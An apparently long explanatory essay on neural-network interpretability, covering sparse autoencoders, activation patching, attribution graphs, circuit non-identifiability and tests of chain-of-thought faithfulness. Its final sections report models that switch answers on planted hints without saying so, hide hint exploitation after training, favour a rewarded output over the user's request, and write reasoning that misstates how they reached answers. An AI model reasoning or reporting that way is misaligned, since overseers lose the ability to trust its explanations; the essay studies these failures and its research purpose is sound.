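Rudin's rule list takes facts that people already understand, such as age, as its inputs, so it has no hidden first stage. Every deep design here has a hidden stage that turns pixels or words into the similarities, concept scores or contributions that the user sees. Two concept bottlenecks could compute the same concept scores for every photograph by different steps, like the two versions of the lender's OR function. If they also used the same final weights, their explanations would always be identical.

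How much this matters depends on what the user wants to do. A doctor who sees "bone spur: 0.9" can check the X-ray and change the score if they disagree, without knowing how the network produced it. An engineer who wants to know why the network reports bone spurs that aren't there has to look inside the first stage, which is as opaque as any other deep network.

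## Do explanations of the internal computation escape the criticism?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the steps a trained network takes by studying its neurons, weights and internal values. It works on ordinary networks, so researchers don't have to redesign them and lose accuracy. It is also post-hoc, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) acknowledges, because the analysis starts after training. Unlike attribution, it draws evidence from measuring and changing values inside the network as well as at its input. That evidence can rule out some accounts of how a network reached its answer, but often more than one remains.

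### From where to what

A heatmap that highlights a husky's eyes doesn't show whether the network responded to their colour or their outline. Concept-based attribution is meant to show this by scoring learned patterns inside the network instead of pixels. With relevance propagation, for instance, an analyst can stop the backward pass at a convolutional layer and see how much relevance each feature map received. She can then continue the pass from one feature map alone to get a separate heatmap for that pattern. To name the pattern, she looks at the training images that activate it most strongly. The explanation might be that a detector for pale eyes added 3 points to the husky score and a detector for pointed ears added 2.

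This is more informative than a single heatmap, but the scores are still shares assigned under a chosen rule, and the names are the analyst's interpretation. Many neurons can't be given one name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This probably happens because the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, although they are internal to the network, unlike pixels or an applicant's income. For a list of activations x, a common version computes

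a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Va

and training chooses W, b and V to make this as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ · Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second penalises activity, so only a few of the features aᵢ are above zero for any input. The autoencoder in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* splits the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 features.

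To name a feature, researchers usually read the passages that activate it most. This shows when the feature is active but not what the network does with it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, have the same weakness. A probe may find that a layer contains information about grammar, but the network may not use that information to produce its output, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

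Attribution scores for these internal features don't solve the problem either. In a study of GPT-2 Small, integrated gradients, SHAP and gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the effects of changing the features. The researchers also tested the methods on sentences they had edited. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the methods identified the affected features with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only opinion word, the score was 0.520, barely above chance.

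### Changing a value inside the network

Changing an internal value is the direct way to find out what it does. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network, replaces one internal value with another, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the value from a run on a different input.

Patching can give evidence about the steps of a computation. It can distinguish the two ways of computing the lender's OR function, which testing on different applicants cannot do. If we set the result of the multiplication to 0 for an applicant with both advantages, one version's output rises from 1 to 2 while the other's stays at 1.

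Researchers use patching to look for circuits, which are parts of the network's computation graph said to carry out a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they patch everything outside it and call the circuit faithful if the output stays close to the original.

The result depends on the values researchers patch in, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that zeros may be unlike any values that occurred in training, and that a circuit tested on a sample of replacement values may fail on nearby ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds that the circuit a search returns can depend heavily on how researchers measure performance and where they set the threshold for success.

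Researchers can find a circuit without knowing what algorithm it runs. Causal abstraction tests a claim about the algorithm by checking whether each step corresponds to something in the network that behaves the same way under intervention. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds a and b before it adds c, with a + b held at a place she believes she has found. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), then repeats the run with the value at that place copied from a run on (4, 5, 7). If the place holds a + b, its value changes from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds b + c instead, its value changes from 5 to 12, and the answer should be 1 + 12 = 13. The two algorithms always give the same sum on ordinary runs, but they predict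 different answers for this swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts.

### Attribution graphs

Interchange interventions require someone to guess the algorithm in advance. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method to search for intermediate steps without a prior guess. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows which internal features were active for one prompt and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output.

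A language model mainly alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, which are words or parts of words, and MLP layers process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, which predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using sparse features that people can more often interpret. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs a set of activations. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

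For a particular prompt, the researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and fix the attention weights at the values they had in Claude. Wherever the transcoder's result differs from Claude's, they add an error term to make up the difference. They call the result a local replacement model. With the attention fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier contributions, so the edge from feature s to feature t is simply

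A = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to t. This is gradient times input, applied between internal features. Here the contributions add up exactly, because this part of the replacement model is linear.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program removes the ones that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth, while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand.

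### From Dallas to Austin

The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, with Texas left unnamed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. An attribution that gave high scores to "capital" and "Dallas" would fit either possibility.

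The attribution graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The word "capital" activated another group of features, which the researchers labelled "say a capital" because they make the model more likely to output the name of a capital city. This group and the Texas group both fed into features that make the model more likely to output "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step path.

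Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Claude itself, not the replacement model. They suppressed one group of features at a time and measured what happened to the others:

| Group suppressed | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed | Capitals of other states |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" became weaker, Texas hardly changed | "Say Austin" features became weaker |
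| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" features became weaker | Words that aren't capitals |

In their most convincing test, they ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The substituted features determined the answer even though the prompt still named Dallas and the shortcut to Austin should still have been available, which we would not expect if Claude were relying on a memorised sentence about Dallas.

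The swap is good evidence that Claude has an intermediate representation of the state and can use it to choose a capital, but weaker evidence about how much the two-step path contributed to the original answer. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, a stronger change than switching them off and one that may never occur in ordinary use. For some substitutes that weren't US states, they also had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

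Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But Ameisen and colleagues report that the team usually tried interventions at several layers and kept the layer with the largest effect. The intervention technique also guarantees some agreement between the explanation and the results, because it holds the earlier layers at values calculated from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the technique does not guarantee.

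### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Other examples show where the method fails.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that B came from features active on the correct option, but not how the model had identified that option. The model did so through attention, which the method does not explain because it takes the attention weights as given. In another example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, which have no interpretation and no inputs to trace.

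Inactive features can matter too. Claude has features that favour saying it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. An ordinary graph shows only active features, so it would leave out this suppression. A graph can also be more detailed than the researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve, although a person would probably say Claude was choosing the same word each time.

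Besides leaving things out, the graph can be wrong. The replacement model is a surrogate, so Rudin's argument applies to it too. On a varied set of prompts that a smaller, 18-layer language model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, the best transcoder alone predicted the same next token as the original for only half. The researchers add error terms to make the outputs match exactly, so that match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

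To complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a language model has to name Denmark. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, replaced this path with features in the first layer. It also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. This shorter graph is easier to read, and the philosophers who defend idealization might accept it. But an engineer who used it to find where the loop occurred would get the wrong answer.

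Researchers can measure this kind of error by making the same change in the replacement model and the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. That is much higher than the correlation between SHAP scores and measured effects in GPT-2 Small, though the two studies tested different things.

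Researchers have since extended the method to models that work with images. *DifFRACT* (2026) built attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] and checked them by removing features in the original generator. It reports that the graphs predicted the effects of these removals about as well as earlier graphs had for a language model, in a similar but not identical test. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to models that take both pictures and text. Human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph, so part of the explanation depends on their judgement.

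### Many circuits for the same behaviour

An intervention can show that a proposed mechanism affects the output, but another mechanism might pass the same test. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests for a valid explanation. Hadad and colleagues use a small logical network to illustrate different kinds of minimal circuit. The same network also shows how identifiability can fail.

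The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, or XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Two equal values cancel, so the output always equals x₂. If we set every component except v₁ to zero, the output is still x₂, and the natural explanation is that the network copies its second input. But if we keep only v₂ and v₄, the output is x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which also equals x₂, and the explanation becomes that the network mixes the inputs and then removes the first.

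There are 64 ways to choose which components to keep, and 16 of them reproduce the network's output for every possible input. Five of those 16 circuits have no unnecessary parts. They are v₁ alone and four pairs, such as v₂ and v₄. Choosing the smallest circuit gives a unique answer, v₁, but the network runs all six components, so being smallest doesn't make v₁ the real mechanism and the others irrelevant.

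Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a tiny network trained to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted perfectly.

A single circuit can have many interpretations partly because some combinations of values never occur. A network can compute XOR by checking "x₁ but not x₂", checking "x₂ but not x₁", and combining the results in a final neuron. OR and XOR differ only when both checks are true, which can't happen. We could therefore describe the final neuron as either one, and we couldn't tell from any input to the network which description was right.

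Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with possible algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched their steps. Several algorithms had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1, the highest possible score, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network. These results are more worrying than the number of circuits because interchange interventions are meant to distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs.

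We can't infer from a tiny network how many explanations a language model would have. A model that has learned thousands of tasks might have fewer alternative explanations, or it might have more because it is larger, and no one can check every circuit to find out. There is some evidence that language models have the problem too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can get several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

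Sawant and Krejčí raise a different problem when they discuss universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If universality were false, researchers would have to analyze every new network from scratch. The Clock and Pizza networks suggest that it holds only at some levels of description. But even if every network developed the same circuits, researchers would still need a way to tell which of the 85 they were looking at.

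### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to respond to the photographs. It had tested a very large number of points in the brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Studies have found plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The best-known case is the 2018 randomization tests of saliency maps. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features when they applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. Other studies it cites found circuits in random networks, or algorithms that passed causal abstraction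 tests on them.

An explanation of a random network can be true. Text has structure before a network processes it, and random layers preserve some of that structure, so a sparse autoencoder may correctly find a feature that responds to dates. It would be wrong to conclude that training produced the feature. In causal abstraction, a sufficiently flexible search for matching parts can do much of the computation itself, so that almost any algorithm appears to fit.

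The paper recommends comparing every result with results from networks that lack the mechanism in question. To test an explanation, a researcher applies the same method to B random versions of the network and counts how many, k, give a result at least as good. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one. Researchers can also test a narrower claim by randomising just one part of the network or shuffling the labels.

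The paper compares probes on trained networks with probes on random ones. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers came closer. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from a small language model's activations, and its final layers clearly did better than those of random networks.

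Some explanations therefore pass the tests, which distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in its input. A comparison with guessing can't do this. However, the paper's new experiments cover only probes, and its case against sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction relies on other people's work. Passing is also limited evidence for an explanation. All 85 circuits in the XOR network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a comparison with random networks wouldn't distinguish between them.

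### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to choose between them. This mainly affects attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders, which fit a description to recorded inputs, outputs or activations. Restricting the explanations allowed, for instance by requiring a simpler probe, can reduce it. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects circuits and other methods based on interventions. Here, a stricter limit on the size of the explanation may make things worse by leaving out one of those mechanisms.

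The paper's example is a model in which two internal values, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. A circuit keeps one or both of the values and sets the rest to 0:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

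The usual test of a circuit covers only the first two columns of results, and all three circuits pass it. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because A and B play identical roles. The interventions in the last two columns do, because only the circuit with both values predicts their results correctly.

Here we knew which interventions to try, but in a large network two mechanisms may overlap for some inputs and not others, and no one knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied, including the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Researchers have also removed parts of language models that seemed important and seen little change, because other parts compensated. A part can therefore contribute to an answer even if removing it makes no difference, just as the word "dull" was sufficient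 but not necessary for a film review's negative label.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even with a perfect test for circuits, searching for the best circuit might take too long. An example attribution graph from Ameisen and colleagues has 55 nodes after pruning, which gives about 36 million billion possible subsets of nodes. The unpruned graph has vastly more.

An algorithm might find a circuit without checking every candidate, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any algorithm can do this for every network. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that a version of the problem is computationally hard even with complete access to the network, and remains hard if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*,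 extended the analysis to many kinds of circuit and found that finding most of them is intractable in general, though some less ambitious searches are feasible.

These results concern the worst case, so a fast method could still work on the networks people train. Similarly, the theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients doesn't show that attributions always mislead. But given these results, a researcher who has found a small circuit usually can't claim it is the smallest.

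Hadad and colleagues show that stronger claims about a circuit's minimality take more tests to establish. The weakest kind of minimal circuit has at least one part whose removal breaks it. A program can find such a circuit by repeatedly halving the range in which removing parts starts to break it, which takes about 20 tests for a network with a million components. Making sure that no single part is unnecessary can take up to the square of the number of components, or a trillion tests for the same network. Even then, the circuit might still work with two parts removed together. In their logical network, the circuit made up of v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if we remove any one component, but works if we remove both v₂ and v₃.

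Each test can also take a lot of computation. Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to those inputs could make such a circuit disagree with the network. They instead used software to prove that a circuit stays within a set distance of the network's output for every input in a continuous region. Their circuits were much more robust, but they tested the method on small image classifiers common in verification research. Most methods for finding circuits offer no such guarantee. Such a proof would also not show that a circuit is the only one that fits, since all 16 circuits in the logical network match its output exactly.

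### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if several explanations fit the same network. Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that mechanistic interpretability should find it, so they need evidence that rules out the alternatives. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network, so they can accept two explanations that do so equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view, but argues that researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer and report every explanation that the evidence doesn't rule out.

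An explanation often doesn't need to be unique to be useful for prediction. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies language models that look up documents to answer questions but sometimes give answers the documents don't support. It reports that correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected attribution graphs, and so presents a classifier trained to estimate from a graph's shape whether the answer is reliable. If the classifier works on new cases, it could usefully warn users about unreliable answers even if a different transcoder would have produced a different graph. It would not show them why a particular answer was wrong.

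Controlling a model requires a more complete explanation. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from giving a harmful answer, and finds a circuit that is enough to produce it. If a second mechanism can also produce it, disabling the circuit won't prevent the answer. She needs to know about every mechanism that could produce the answer, though she doesn't need the one true description of the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues think their method could find some dangerous behaviour by luck, but that there is a significant chance it would miss the part of the computation that matters.

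The same distinction applies to the Dallas example. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude supports a prediction about what Claude will answer if someone changes its representation of the state. It doesn't support the claim that Claude names Austin only because it has worked out that Dallas is in Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues don't make that claim. An intervention can show that an internal step affects an answer, but the step may not be the whole process, and other descriptions of it may also fit.

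## Can a language model report its own reasoning?

If someone asks a language model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation is post-hoc and can't have influenced that answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, and this text may be part of the decision process.

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each from all the earlier ones, including its own. Any reasoning it writes before an answer is therefore part of the input from which it computes that answer. A saliency map has no such connection to the decision, because it is not part of the network's input. But a model can leave some of its input unused. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning which comes before an answer needn't have caused it.

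### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered 95. Anthropic traced two paths to that answer, one for its rough size and one for its last digit. Suppose the first narrows the answer to between 90 and 99, and the second finds that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Only 95 fits both, so the model would have reached it without carrying the 1.

Researchers could distinguish the two methods by intervening on the model. If they made the last-digit path give 8, as it would for 6 plus 2, the parallel paths would lead to 98. A schoolchild who made the same change would have nothing to carry and would get 88. The method the model describes therefore gives the correct sum, but anyone who used it to predict the result of this intervention would be wrong.

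The researchers also traced reasoning that came before an answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, a step that also appeared in its text. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead to it. Failing to find the cosine calculation is weaker evidence than finding the square root step, because the tracing is incomplete.

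### Does the text mention the hint?

Tracing takes hours even for a short prompt, so most studies use a simpler test. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a full account of the decision should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models changed their answers but didn't mention why in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When further training taught models to exploit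 hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and found that it did so openly in 69.7 per cent of cases, from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. A second procedure searched for telltale words first and used a panel of three models for the unclear cases:

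| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge (%) | Acknowledged, by the word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer in the question's data tags | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer the grading system expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Answer from a stolen key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two procedures differ most on the professor hint, probably because the word search accepts any text that mentions a professor, even if the model then justifies its answer in another way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge may have been more lenient. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model's reasoning is, but even with the higher score, the model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in four.

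These models produce a long reasoning text and then a separate reply, and someone who reads only the reply will usually see no mention of the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6 per cent of the replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

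### Silent about the hint but still part of the process

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models, whose texts omitted the hint at least 80 per cent of the time, and examined whether the texts that omitted it had still helped to change the answer.

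To find out, they mixed questions and texts from different runs. Let p(question, text) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(original question, original text)

indirect effect = p(original question, text written under the hint) − p(original question, original text)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the text the model wrote without it raises the probability to 0.4, a direct effect of 0.3. Removing the hint but supplying the text the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, an indirect effect of 0.2. The indirect effect must come through the text, since the hint is absent.

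With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and task, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. The hint seems to bias the model's argument, which then influences the answer. The text is a step in the decision, but it doesn't show why the model argued that way. Knowing that the text affected the answer therefore doesn't help a reader tell whether the hint mattered.

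The language model used to identify silent texts recognised only 31 per cent of those that people had marked as mentioning the hint, so some texts it labelled silent did mention it. But two of the paper's other tests gave the same findings on texts with no hint words.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, that chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 texts. They interpreted this as evidence that the model leaves the hint out for lack of space. But if each text had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance across 16 texts would still be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and most users read only one text.

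### Cutting the reasoning short

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer.

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on two sets of school science questions and a third, similar set, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while on algebra the reasoning raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent.

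The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the percentage of the whole population that has at least four. The model originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 in its text and chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the text and let the model continue, it calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The written numbers clearly affected this answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the text or may have corrected the mistake.

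Another possibility is that the extra tokens help by giving the model more room to compute, whatever their content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, which counts against this. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from information encoded in the phrasing. These results are from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

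In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two much newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each text, they forced the model to answer, used a probe to predict its final answer from its activations, and used another model to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods found the final answer almost from the start, long before the text indicated one. The model's answer was in effect already fixed while its text still presented the question as open.

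On graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at closer to the same pace. The paper measures how differently the answer became available inside the model and in its text, where zero means the two kept pace. Using the probe, this difference was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the general questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so a model's text doesn't always keep pace on hard questions. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Forcing an answer avoids this problem, and it gave the same pattern.

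### Do the explanation and the answer share causes?

Nobody can test a post-hoc explanation by cutting it short, since the answer already exists. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use activation patching instead. They change a few words of a question so that its correct answer changes, then restore one internal value at a time from the original run. How far each value brings back the original answer goes into a grid, Cₐ, with a cell for every word and layer. A second grid, Cₑ, records the same for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

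(Cₐ · Cₑ) / (|Cₐ| |Cₑ|)

The score equals 1 if the same internal values matter in the same proportions for the explanation and the answer, and is near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Across three tasks and six versions of Google's Gemma 2, scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. Versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than their counterparts without that training in all nine comparisons, but even the best explanation only partly shared its causes with the answer.

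A high score would not show that the explanation is true, because the measure does not test whether its claims are accurate. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 and its answer of 95 could both depend heavily on the digits 6 and 9, at the same layers, even though the explanation is wrong. The measure can still reveal an explanation that comes from a different part of the network than the answer.

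### Training models to describe their activations

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, developers could train them on the results of experiments instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with the language model Qwen3-8B. They gave it questions with hints, removed each hint to see whether the answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. The copy's predictions were exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a different model with the same training and 8.9 per cent for Qwen without training. When the task was to predict the effects of patching an internal value, the figures were 64.0, 54.1 and 5.0 per cent, in the same order.

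These are good checks because the experiment supplies the right answer, and they suggest that a model has some advantage in describing itself. But the copy learned to predict the outcomes of particular interventions, which is less than describing the steps between an intervention and its outcome. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that whether an explanation is faithful depends on the decisions of the model that gives it, so developers can't reuse one set of correct explanations for other models, or even throughout one model's training.

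Other researchers feed activations to a second model and ask it questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests such models on information they have to get from the activations because it is absent from the text they receive. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so an oracle's failure to report a concept doesn't show that the activation lacks it.

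Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions or correct answers. One copy of a model turns an activation h into a description z, and another turns the description back into an activation ĥ(z). Training makes the error as small as possible:

|h − ĥ(z)|²

The descriptions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers then edited a description to test whether it reflected anything the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at that point mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits with mice, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new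 endings were "mouse" and "house".

A second edit gives stronger evidence. A prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often. The edit didn't specify which numbers to output, so it must have affected something earlier in the computation.

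Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four describers that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the text that the model was reading, or contradicted it. When the model read a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a similar describer that they had trained named Kristopher Ellis instead. Some of the unsupported claims may be accurate, since a correct report that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit" would also lack support in the text, but this would not explain the wrong name.

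The training objective helps to explain the errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions of activations with rival descriptions by how well each reconstructed the activation. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A description can therefore identify the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation contains.

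Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, read out candidate words from a model's layers at each token of its reasoning, and train a classifier on the patterns to flag reasoning that has become unfaithful. This could show where in a text to look more closely, but the classifier needs training examples that someone has already judged for faithfulness.

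### Checking a written reason

Suppose a lender's language model writes that an applicant's debts take up 45 per cent of her income, that the limit is 40 per cent, and that the lender should therefore refuse her. The lender can change 45 to 35 in the reasoning and let the model continue. If it now recommends approval, the written comparison was a step in the decision. If it still recommends refusal, but on new grounds, the comparison may have been only a plausible reason for a decision the model had already made. The second outcome is more likely when the model could have decided without writing out its reasoning, as with the easy science questions.

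This test can't find a reason that the text leaves out, and the model may have used one even if the written reason passes. If the lender suspects that the applicant's address counted against her, it has to change the address in the application, run the model again and compare the recommendations. An explanation that the model gives after refusing her can't have affected the decision, so the lender can only check whether it correctly predicts what the model does with altered applications.

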